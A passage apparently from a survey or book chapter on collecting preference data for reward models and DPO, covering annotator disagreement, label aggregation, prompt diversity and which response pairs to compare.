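Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotations often don't record genuine preferences, but many of the items they treated as similar deserved different scores. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but the responses were also identical in only 65. In the rest, annotators gave different scores to different responses, as they were supposed to. At the same threshold, the appendix reports far more inconsistent PRISM pairs, 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%). The median of 56% may come from this larger pool.

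The best evidence is 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same. One annotator saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of these cases involved content, such as greetings, on which people would hardly have a preference. Another 14 involved responses that a person could reasonably see in two ways. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem either balanced or evasive, and one annotator scored it 87 and then 54.

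The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of these pairs equivalent. In one of the other four, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Annotators scored the second prompt 23 points higher on average, and the researchers also thought it should score higher.

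For the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the differences were above 15 points and 17% were above 30. Even in these pairs, wording may have affected the scores. Two prompts ask how to take an app apart to find its weaknesses, but one adds "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps". The study also looked at scores rather than comparisons, and an annotator whose scores drift by 20 points may still prefer the same response every time she sees the pair.

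Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. (The appendix gives 17 prompts for this filter and 11 for the opposite one, so the percentage may combine the two.) For this analysis, they measured inconsistency by how much an annotator's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to her scores on randomly chosen prompts. Someone who carefully distinguished mild from serious privacy violations could therefore count as inconsistent, and removing her could make the data worse. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

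Giving annotators exactly the same items again would provide clearer evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of 10,000 items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

### Training on pairs with high or low agreement

Gooding and Mansoor tested whether reward models learn more from pairs on which annotators agree. They drew four sets of 2,000 pairs from Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons that had more than one label: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced mix and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set. On 1,267 other comparisons, the model trained on the balanced mix was the most accurate, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was the least accurate.

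They also checked how well each model's scores matched expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

It makes sense that the low-agreement set did badly, since the label on an 11–11 pair is effectively random. Gooding and Mansoor also warn that when everyone agrees on a pair, the two responses tend to differ in obvious ways, so a reward model may learn only superficial features from them. The table supports this for coherence and relevance but not for factual consistency, where the high-agreement set did best.

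The random and mixed sets had similar spreads of agreement, yet their correlations for factual consistency differed by 0.34. Chance may therefore explain many of the differences between the three better sets. The test comparisons were also sampled at random, which favours training sets with a similar spread. The experiment is good evidence against training only on contested pairs, but it doesn't show that a balanced mix is better than a random sample.

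### Weighting annotators by reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is. The method makes an initial guess at the true preference for each pair and measures how often each annotator matches it. It then gives reliable annotators more influence over the next guess and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. It drops pairs whose most probable verdict is a tie and gives more weight to pairs with more agreement. With five equally reliable annotators and the standard scaling, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51.

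The table shows the results for DPO on Arena-Hard.

| Model and dataset | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with reliability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 36.9 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | 74.4 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 36.9 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.9 |

Weighting helped in three of the four cases, though on HelpSteer2 it only returned Llama to about its starting score. Weighting also raised the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, another automated test, by 1 to 3 points in all four cases.

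Much of these gains may come from dropping doubtful pairs rather than from knowing which annotators are reliable. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the labels in the same position in each record as the work of one person, and the method still helped. It classified 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, compared with about 12% when all annotators counted equally. Simply removing the MultiPref pairs on which annotators were least confident produced about half of Llama's gain on Arena-Hard.

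The method assumes that each pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues call this a statistical device, not a claim that only one answer is correct. But an annotator with unusual tastes gets a low reliability score, just as a careless one does.

### Recovering a common standard or preserving the split

The argument for averaging or filtering disagreement is that independent errors cancel out and leave a standard that most people share. This works well when a question has a right answer. If 20% of annotators believe the false explanation of sunsets, the developer should overrule them.

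Critics reply that majority voting also removes legitimate minority views. The more labels it uses, the more often the minority view is lost. When 73% of people prefer the simple sunset explanation, a majority of three annotators picks it 82% of the time, and a majority of 25 more than 99% of the time. A reward model trained on individual labels would settle at a score gap of 1, while one trained on three-person majorities would settle at 1.5. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their reward models, trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels, gave an average score gap of 1.57 to pairs on which annotators agreed and 1.34 to pairs on which they strongly preferred opposite responses.

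Datasets with many labels per pair suggest that such splits are common for open-ended prompts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 labels on each of 500 pairs, and annotators often disagreed about which response was better. Scores from reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed. Part of that drop may be statistical, because correlations tend to fall when items differ little in average quality. Even with 25 labels, a 50–50 split has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

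One person can also find several responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged all of them. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would discard an acceptable answer. For example, a question about the year of independence could have the answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting that share at random would still have given about 80% of prompts two or more majority winners. The 79% figure therefore doesn't show that the groups shared a view.

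The simplest alternative to majority voting is to keep every label. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Training on all the ratings reduced the toxicity of models' responses about 53% more than training on majority votes. However, it also provided about three times as many training examples (5,475 ratings for 1,761 responses), which could explain much of the gain. Lower average toxicity also doesn't show that the models preserved minority views.

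Minority preferences may not survive training, because a low $\beta$ exaggerates majorities. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example in which 80% of people prefer one of two responses that were equally likely before training. A policy trained with a $\beta$ of 0.1 then gives that response 99.9999% of the time. The paper proposes separate controls for variety and for staying close to the starting model. At one setting of these controls, the policy in this example would give each response as often as people prefer it.

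Another approach is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues found that such a model was 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to rank a random contested pair as more contested than a random pair that annotators agreed on. A developer could then have the policy ask what the user wants, or offer both kinds of answer.

Developers could also train a separate model for each social group. Ali and colleagues found some differences between groups, such as men rating the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. But Krippendorff's alpha within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, so a model for women or for conservatives would still average over people who disagree.

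The best argument for a common standard is that annotators can disagree without holding different values. Someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 has no stable preference for a model to represent. Slocum and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that favouring the majority helps when the variation is random error, and their method worked best between the standard and proportional settings. Annotators are also rarely a representative sample of the public, so a model that reproduced their disagreements wouldn't necessarily represent the public's views.

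The critics' best reply is that majority voting treats disagreement as error before anyone has checked whether it is. If a developer keeps only the majority's choice, nobody can recover the minority view later. Storing every label with an anonymous annotator number avoids this loss and still lets the developer average the labels. The reply is stronger for style and taste than for facts, where developers often collect several labels so that the majority can overrule the minority.

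### Three labels on one pair, or one label on three

A developer who can afford three labels can ask three people about one pair or ask about three different pairs. Each label requires reading one prompt and two responses, so the amount of reading is the same if the texts are of similar length. New pairs also cost little beyond the label. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), generating more responses is relatively cheap, while human labels are costly.

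Suppose one response in each pair is better, all annotators identify it with the same accuracy, and they make their errors independently. The table gives the total information, in bits, that three labels provide about which responses are better.

| Annotator accuracy | One label on each of three pairs | Three labels on one pair | Only the majority of those three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
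| 72% | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 1.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

New pairs provide more information in every row, and their advantage grows with accuracy because a third opinion adds little when the first is probably right. Storing only the majority vote loses information even for a developer who cares only about accuracy. Real annotators also tend to make the same mistakes. If annotators were 72% accurate and their errors were independent, a three-person majority would be 81% accurate, but Stiennon and colleagues measured only 77% agreement with researchers. The researchers' own errors may explain some of that gap.

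Three labels are also too few to show whether a pair is contested. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, three annotators will be unanimous 37% of the time.

Extra labels for the same pair are more useful in a test set than in training data. A reward model that always picked the better response would score only 72% against single labels that are right 72% of the time. For training, most labels should go to new pairs. With 10,000 labels, a developer could use 9,000 for new pairs, 500 for a second label from a different annotator and 500 for a second label from the same annotator. The 1,000 repeat labels would be enough to estimate the average difference between $D_{\text{diff}}$ and $D_{\text{same}}$ to within about 5 percentage points.

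## Diversity of prompts

A developer who uses most labels on new pairs still has to decide what the new prompts should ask for. Ten thousand comparisons could cover ten thousand requests for explanations aimed at children, or a mix of requests for letters, code, recipes and jokes.

Prompt diversity is the chance that two prompts drawn at random from a dataset differ in a way that could change which response people prefer. Prompts can differ in at least seven such ways. The table shows the sunset prompt with one change at a time.

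| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Write a four-line poem about a red sunset. |
| Subject | Explain to a ten-year-old why magnets attract iron. |
| Language | The sunset prompt in French |
| Difficulty | Derive how dust in the air changes the colour of a sunset. |
| Length | The sunset prompt with a textbook chapter pasted below it |
| Number of turns | "Now make it shorter", as the third message of a conversation |
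| Kind of user | "y is sky red at nite", typed by the ten-year-old |

Diversity of prompts is separate from diversity of responses, which concerns the candidates for a single prompt, and from diversity of annotators, which concerns who judges them. If a thousand people from fifty countries compared four very different answers to the sunset question, the dataset would still contain only one prompt.

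### Measuring it

For a dimension that divides into categories, such as task or language, the definition leads directly to a number. If $p_k$ is the share of prompts in category $k$, two random prompts fall into the same category with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. With $K$ equally common categories this is $1/K$, so its reciprocal gives the effective number of categories:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

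A dataset that is 90% English and 10% French has 1.2 effective languages, not 2.

Other measures look at the wording. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, count two-word sequences and define diversity as

$$d = u \cdot m^{0.5}$$

where $u$ is the share of distinct sequences among all the sequences in the dataset and $m$ is the number of prompts. The scores of their trained models rose in a nearly straight line with $d$, and the fit was much better than with $m$ alone. However, scores rise more slowly as a dataset grows, and so does the square root of $m$, so the square root alone might have fitted nearly as well. They also added 6,000 prompts to an existing 6,000, choosing ones that shared few sequences with the old prompts. This raised $u$ from about 17% to 18% compared with adding prompts at random. The trained models'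 scores rose in five of six tests, by 0.25 points on average over all six, which is little more than noise.

Counting words can also overstate how many different tasks a dataset contains. "Explain tides to a nine-year-old", "My son wants to know how magnets work" and "What's thunder? It's for my first-graders" have almost no words in common, but all three ask for a simple explanation for a child. A reward model trained on thousands of such prompts could learn very little about poems or code. WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, has many prompts that set the same task for different pictures. They open with "As a prompt generator for a generative AI called 'Midjourney'" and ask for descriptions to feed into that image generator.

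Merged public datasets can contain many duplicate prompts, so developers should count the distinct prompts after a merge. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, started from 5,551 prompts in seven datasets and removed 1,276 that specified a persona or were not in English. Of the remaining 4,275 prompts, 712 were exact duplicates and another 192 were near-duplicates in meaning, about a fifth in total.

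### What a reward model learns from one kind of prompt

Annotators see a few thousand prompts, and users later send millions of others. The reward model has to score responses to prompts that no annotator saw, and a feature that predicts quality on one task can lead to wrong scores on another.

Suppose every prompt in a dataset asks for an explanation. When one response is 100 words longer than the other, annotators choose it 73% of the time, because it usually covers more. A reward model that scores responses only by length learns to add one point per 100 words. A user then asks, "In one sentence, why is the sky red at sunset?" The reward model scores a 120-word response one point higher than a 20-word response and predicts that 73% of people would choose the longer one, although perhaps 90% would choose the shorter one.

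Suppose the reward model can also tell whether a prompt asks for brevity. Let $\ell$ be the length in hundreds of words, and let $b$ be 1 if the prompt asks for brevity and 0 otherwise:

$$r = w\,\ell + v\,b\,\ell$$

In the explanations, $b$ is always 0, so $v$ has no effect on the loss, however many explanations are added. Once the data include requests for brevity, $w$ stays at 1 and $v$ settles at −3.2, which makes the total weight on length −2.2 for those requests. A hundred comparisons on such prompts would be enough to estimate that total to within about 0.7 points.

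A real reward model starts from a language model that has already learned what "in one sentence" means, so it may generalize better than this. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although over 96% of its training data was in English. But this kind of generalization is unreliable. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which describes the open Tulu 2 models, reports that DPO on mostly English data significantly lowered performance on a multilingual question-answering test.

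Training on code alone gives similarly mixed results. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two models with DPO on Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset with only programming prompts.

| Test | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Qwen 7B before | Qwen 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 57.9 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 84.5 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 55.0 | 45.1 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
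| HellaSwag (common sense) | 60.4 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 56.2 | 51.6 | 52.1 |

Llama's score fell ten points on science questions and rose nine on questions about misconceptions, while Qwen's scores barely changed outside code. Training on a narrow set of prompts can therefore damage other abilities, but how much depends heavily on the model.

### Where prompts come from

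| Source | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Product logs | Real requests from the people the model will serve | Private details, and a few heavy users |
| Public chat sites | Real requests that anyone can study | Automated traffic, and visitors who are only testing the model |
| Annotators | The developer can ask for whatever is missing | Annotators have to imagine what users want |
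| Synthetic generation | Cheap, and easy to aim at one skill | The prompts vary only as much as the model's ideas do |

Public logs need cleaning before use. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes training on WildChat after removing Midjourney prompts and all conversations from users with more than 100, because many of those users appeared to be programs.

Synthetic prompts have a mixed record. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a later generation of the open Tulu models, generated three sets of prompts, for precise instructions, mathematics and code, by having a model write as various invented people. The instruction set helped, but the mathematics and code sets did not improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average score. Adding real prompts from WildChat generally improved results. *Tulu 3* also compared 100,000 prompts already used in supervised fine-tuning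 with unused prompts from the same sources, and the unused ones did slightly better.

### How OpenAI chose prompts for InstructGPT

People rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, which continued text instead of following orders, so Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators write the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, which the annotators were asked to keep varied. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples. The rest were based on uses that customers had described when they applied to join the waiting list.

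OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT model on this material and used it to collect real instructions from customers. Most of the later prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out models. A recurring notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues did not use prompts from customers' own finished products.

They then applied four rules:

- If several prompts shared a long opening passage, they treated them as duplicates. This catches a template that a customer reuses with new text at the end, but not the same request in different words.
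- They kept at most 200 prompts per user. In a set of 33,207, one user could therefore supply no more than 0.6%. The rule still allows a narrow dataset, because 167 users could fill the whole set.
- They divided training, validation and test data by user. One person's prompts tend to resemble each other, so a random division would have put close relatives of the training prompts into the test.
- They filtered personal information out of the training prompts.

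Annotators sorted the resulting prompts by use.

| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Generation (stories, emails and other new text) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a given text | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

By the formula above, these ten categories amount to 4.0 effective ones. The language dimension is much narrower, at less than 1.1 effective languages.

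OpenAI compared its own prompts with FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks. It trained one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, another on about a million from T0, and a third on human-written answers to about 13,000 of its own prompts. On customers' prompts, annotators preferred the FLAN model's answers to the third model's only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's only 27%. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the academic collections were not diverse enough. Both lean towards classification and short questions, which are easy to grade automatically. But the test prompts came from the same source as OpenAI's training prompts, which favoured its own model. The experiment therefore shows the value of matching prompts to users, and variety is only part of that match. The models were also trained on example answers rather than preference comparisons.

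### What open datasets ask about

Djuhera and colleagues audited five open datasets that developers often use for DPO. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to assign each prompt to one of 12 tasks. The table gives the shares they report for the two largest tasks and leaves out Code-Preference-Pairs, which is all code.

| Dataset | Information seeking | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 51% | – |
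| UltraFeedback | 49% | – |
| TuluDPO | 38% | 17% |
| ORPO | 37% | 29% |

Editing, role playing, brainstorming and planning made up only 2–6% each. The mix was different among prompts from InstructGPT's customers, where brainstorming alone was 11% and the two kinds of question answering came to 15%. The categories don't match exactly, and people use chatbots differently now than in 2022. Still, a developer who relies on these datasets gets very few comparisons of plans or edits.

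A model could get worse at role playing without scoring lower on the usual tests. Djuhera and colleagues, for example, measured knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and code.

Some of the shares are also uncertain. A later table in the same paper lists TuluDPO as 48.6% information seeking and 5.3% mathematics. The difference affects the paper's explanation of why TuluDPO did better than ORPO on a hard mathematics test despite a smaller share of mathematics. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the absolute number of examples may matter more than the share. TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs and ORPO about 40,000. A share of 17% would give TuluDPO about 46,000 mathematics pairs against ORPO's 12,000, which supports the suggestion. A share of 5.3% would give it about 14,000, which would make the explanation much weaker.

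Filtering for quality can unintentionally change the mixture of prompts. Djuhera and colleagues kept only well-written prompts with reliable labels in the first version of their dataset, UltraMix. Information-seeking prompts fell from 48.6% in TuluDPO to 28.5%, and reasoning prompts fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. The researchers later added some less polished prompts to restore the balance.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

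Song and colleagues tested this trade-off directly and found that more responses per prompt worked better. They took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with two responses, and had two other models write two more. They trained models on 48,000 responses, divided in three ways. The scores below are for a training method that uses the full ranking, and come from a separate reward model.

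| Prompts × responses | Pairs implied | Score, 1.3B model | Score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 × 2 | 24,000 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| 16,000 × 3 | 48,000 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| 12,000 × 4 | 72,000 | 55.3 | 57.5 |

Both models did better with half as many prompts with twice as many responses. Evaluation with GPT-4 as the judge gave the same result. This also held with 6,000 responses, and for models trained only to imitate the top response.

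The budget counts responses, though, and the last row has three times as many pairs as the first. Song and colleagues also trained on 24,000 prompts with three responses each, which implies the same 72,000 pairs as the last row. Those models scored 55.5 and 56.3. Across both dataset sizes and both models, the version with more prompts scored higher in three of the four comparisons with equal numbers of pairs, although it also included more responses.

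A reward model ranked all the responses, including the original human-labelled pairs, so the experiment does not show whether annotators would rank four responses as carefully as two.

*Tulu 3* reports a different result from making more pairs out of existing responses. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated by GPT-4. Using every possible pair gives about 383,000 pairs, but DPO on all of them did no better on average than DPO on 64,000. Adding new prompts did improve results. The two studies are compatible because Song and colleagues added new responses, which gave the model better answers to learn from, while re-pairing the same four responses adds almost no new information.

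The best evidence suggests that, for a dataset of a given size, reward models benefit more from additional prompts than from additional responses to each prompt. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) used 11,000 mathematics questions and varied both the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. For example, five solutions to all 11,000 questions make a dataset as large as 40 solutions to an eighth of them. At equal size, reward models trained on more questions were consistently better at picking a correct solution, and their advantage was larger with 64 candidates than with 4. The labels recorded whether each solution was correct, so they did not reflect annotators' preferences.

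*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found no such effect in another kind of mathematical training, in which models imitate another model's long written reasoning. With 64,000 solutions in total, 500 questions with 128 solutions each did about as well as 16,000 questions with 4 each. This held for four base models and five tests. One possible explanation is that the imitating models could already do most of the mathematics and only had to learn a way of working, for which 500 questions were enough. A reward model, by contrast, has to recognise errors, and new questions give it new errors to learn from.

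A developer with a fixed number of human comparisons should therefore usually prefer new prompts, especially when training a reward model. Test sets may be an exception. In simulations in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), tests with more responses per prompt better predicted which reward model would pick good answers, but the benefit of adding more shrank quickly.

### Choosing prompts whose responses differ in quality

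Some prompts are a waste of an annotator's time. If someone asks "Are you an AI assistant?", every response is a version of yes. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a way to find such prompts before anyone labels them. The model writes $n$ responses to a prompt (five in their experiments), and an existing reward model scores them. The preference variance is then

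$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Preference variance is zero if all the responses have the same score, and it can't exceed 0.25. Four responses with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 have a preference variance of 0.075.

Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to use preference variance. They state that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, so the model can't learn much from a prompt with low variance. The first version of their theorem calculates the variance from the policy's own implied scores. Those scores are all equal before training, so the variance is zero, but labelled pairs still change the policy at the first step, so the theorem can't hold for ordinary DPO at that point. A second version uses an external reward model and adds an error term, which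 includes twice the largest disagreement between the reward model's scores and the policy's. A disagreement of 0.125 on a single response is enough for this part of the error term to equal the highest possible variance, so the bound is of little use in practice.

The experiments are better evidence. Guo and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena and trained two models on the highest-variance half, the lowest-variance half, or a random half of each set. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, the high-variance half beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points for both models and both prompt sets. The researchers used the same reward model to choose the prompts and label the pairs, so the high-variance prompts probably also had more reliable labels.

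Another test used UltraFeedback's original labels, which the paper describes as human although GPT-4 produced them. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a score of 34.3, compared with 32.5 for the full dataset and 24.8 before training. The test did not include a random 10%, so it is unclear how much of the gain over the full dataset came from choosing the prompts and how much from training on fewer of them.

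Preference variance scores each prompt separately. A request for help with hacking a computer scores high because some responses comply and others refuse, and a thousand rewordings of it would score just as high. A developer would need to remove duplicates first and then pick high-variance prompts within each task. The developer must then choose which responses to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that its two methods for choosing responses performed well on four collections of prompts.

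### When more variety does not help

Diversity is only useful if it covers prompts that the finished model will receive. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser only on summaries, and it did not need prompts for other tasks. In the audit by Djuhera and colleagues, the code-only dataset gave the best code scores for both models, ahead of the much larger and more varied TuluDPO (70.7 against 67.2 for Llama, and 84.5 against 80.5 for Qwen). However, prompts can vary even within a narrow task. The reward models of Hou and colleagues judged only mathematics and still improved with more questions.

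Adding prompts can also fail to help because the new prompts are badly written. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by quality and sampled several responses to each. A reward model gave lower scores to both the best and the worst responses to poor prompts than to those for better prompts. A vague or incomplete prompt leaves annotators choosing between two bad answers, or between two guesses at what the user meant.

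Lee and colleagues then compared ways of dealing with poor prompts, starting from a mix of 32,000 good and bad prompts. In the rewriting version, GPT-4o listed the faults of any prompt that had produced a low-scoring response and then corrected them. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO.

| Prompts | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 11.9 |
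| Rewritten to fix specific faults | 18.8 |
| Paraphrased without a diagnosis | 9.8 |
| Filtered by reward | 9.0 |
| Filtered by R.I.P. | 8.6 |

Removing the weak prompts gave worse results than keeping them, perhaps because it left less data. The gain from rewriting was smaller for a Mistral model (from 13.0 to 14.6), and results were mixed when the model generated new pairs over several rounds. Human reviewers also found that rewriting had changed the request in about 12% of the rewritten prompts.

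R.I.P. is an earlier method that filters prompts by their responses. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* applied it by keeping a pair only if the rejected response was long and reasonably good and the two scores were close. The rationale is that unclear prompts produce short answers and large gaps. Selecting by preference variance does the opposite, favouring prompts with large differences between responses. A large gap can mean that the prompt is confusing or that it separates good answers from bad ones, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. The length rule also removes every request for a one-sentence answer, so a reward model trained on the remaining data could learn the length preference in the example above.

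Rewriting vague prompts to make them clearer also reduces diversity, because real users send vague prompts. A dataset with only rewritten prompts has no comparisons between a response that guesses what the user meant and one that asks. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to infer the user's intention and to skip a prompt only when the task was very unclear.

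## Choosing which responses to compare

A developer can generate many responses to a prompt but usually pays for only one comparison. Thirty responses to the sunset prompt form 435 possible pairs. Some would contain two nearly identical explanations, while others would pair an explanation with an off-topic response.

Comparing two nearly identical responses, or two where one is plainly off topic, is a poor use of an annotator's time. Lambert gives an example of how noisy preference data can be, in which ChatGPT showed him two responses with almost the same content. A choice between near copies may depend on a stray word or on which response came first. When one response is off topic, like the soup recipe, the label is reliable, but it teaches the reward model only to prefer responses that stay on the subject.

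### The least predictable label

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label is least predictable when the two responses have equal scores, and this is also when it gives the most information about the score gap. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate a quantity. If $q$ is the probability that the first response wins, one label provides $q(1-q)$ of Fisher information about the gap. This is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.02 when they differ by 4.

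*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing responses with fairly similar rewards for a related reason. The estimated reward gap is 0.85 if 7 of 10 annotators choose the same response, but infinite if all 10 do.

These calculations assume that annotators are fully attentive. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models inattention by multiplying the score gap by a factor below 1, which multiplies the information at a tie by the square of that factor. If the factor is 0.5, an annotator provides 0.06 of information on a tied pair, less than the 0.10 that a fully attentive annotator provides when the gap is 2.

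A reward model also has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it needs to learn which features people value, not just the gap between two particular responses. Suppose its score is a weight $w$ times a single feature, such as clarity, and the true weight is 1. If two responses differ by $d$ in clarity, the label's information about the weight is

$$I(w) = d^2\, q(1-q)$$

| Difference in clarity, and score gap | Chance that the clearer response wins | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
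|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The most useful pair in this example has a gap of 2.4, even though 92% of annotators would choose the same response. Near copies reveal almost nothing about the weight because they barely differ in clarity. With several features, however, the best pairs can be near-ties. If one explanation is clearer and the other more accurate, the label shows how people weigh clarity against accuracy. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) therefore selects pairs in which the responses have different features and the result is uncertain.

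A label can also be hard to predict because people are evenly split. The label for the summaries that got 11 votes each would remain hard to predict after a thousand more votes. A developer who wants to find where the reward model lacks training data needs to distinguish those cases from even splits, for example by training several reward models and looking for pairs on which they disagree.

The case for labelling near-ties is stronger if the goal is to predict the winner of every pair. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) criticise methods that collect labels where the estimated gap between two responses is least certain. If the gap is estimated to lie between 1 and 5, the winner is already clear even though the range is wide. They would instead label a pair whose gap lies between −0.2 and 0.3, because either response could be the winner. Their algorithms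 needed fewer labels than earlier methods on synthetic data and existing preference datasets.

But it takes many votes to settle a near-tie, and the result may matter little. With a gap of 0.1, the better response wins 52.5% of the time, and distinguishing that from an even split would take about 1,500 independent votes, compared with about 18 for a gap of 1. A policy that picked the wrong response in the near-tie would lose only 0.1 points. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should order all the responses correctly, not just find a good one.

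### One model, several models or the current policy

Responses from one model share a style, so annotators are more likely to judge the content. But they can be so similar that annotators have little to judge. Responses from several models vary more in quality, but they also differ in vocabulary and formatting. If one model usually wins, the reward model may learn to recognise that model's habits instead of the qualities that made it win.

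Sampling from the current policy produces the errors that training needs to correct, but a weak policy may not produce any good responses to choose.

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared on-policy pairs with static pairs, built from UltraFeedback responses that other models had written in advance. They labelled both sets with PairRM, a small preference model, and trained three models with DPO for two rounds. The table gives the change in length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score. The second round shown starts from the model already trained on static pairs.

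| Model | Score before training | First round: static | First round: on-policy | Second round: static | Second round: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

On-policy data was three times as effective as static data for Llama in the first round, but less than half as effective for Zephyr. After a round of training on static pairs, Zephyr also gained more from its own responses than from static ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that training has an early stage, when varied responses help most, and a later stage, when high-quality responses help most. The changes for Phi-2 are too small to conclude much from.

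A simpler explanation for Zephyr is that its own first responses were poor. *InCo-DPO* (2025) supports this. It found that pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B, a much stronger model, were better than on-policy pairs for a Mistral model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, but worse for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had more training.

The benefit of on-policy data may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that it helped mainly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

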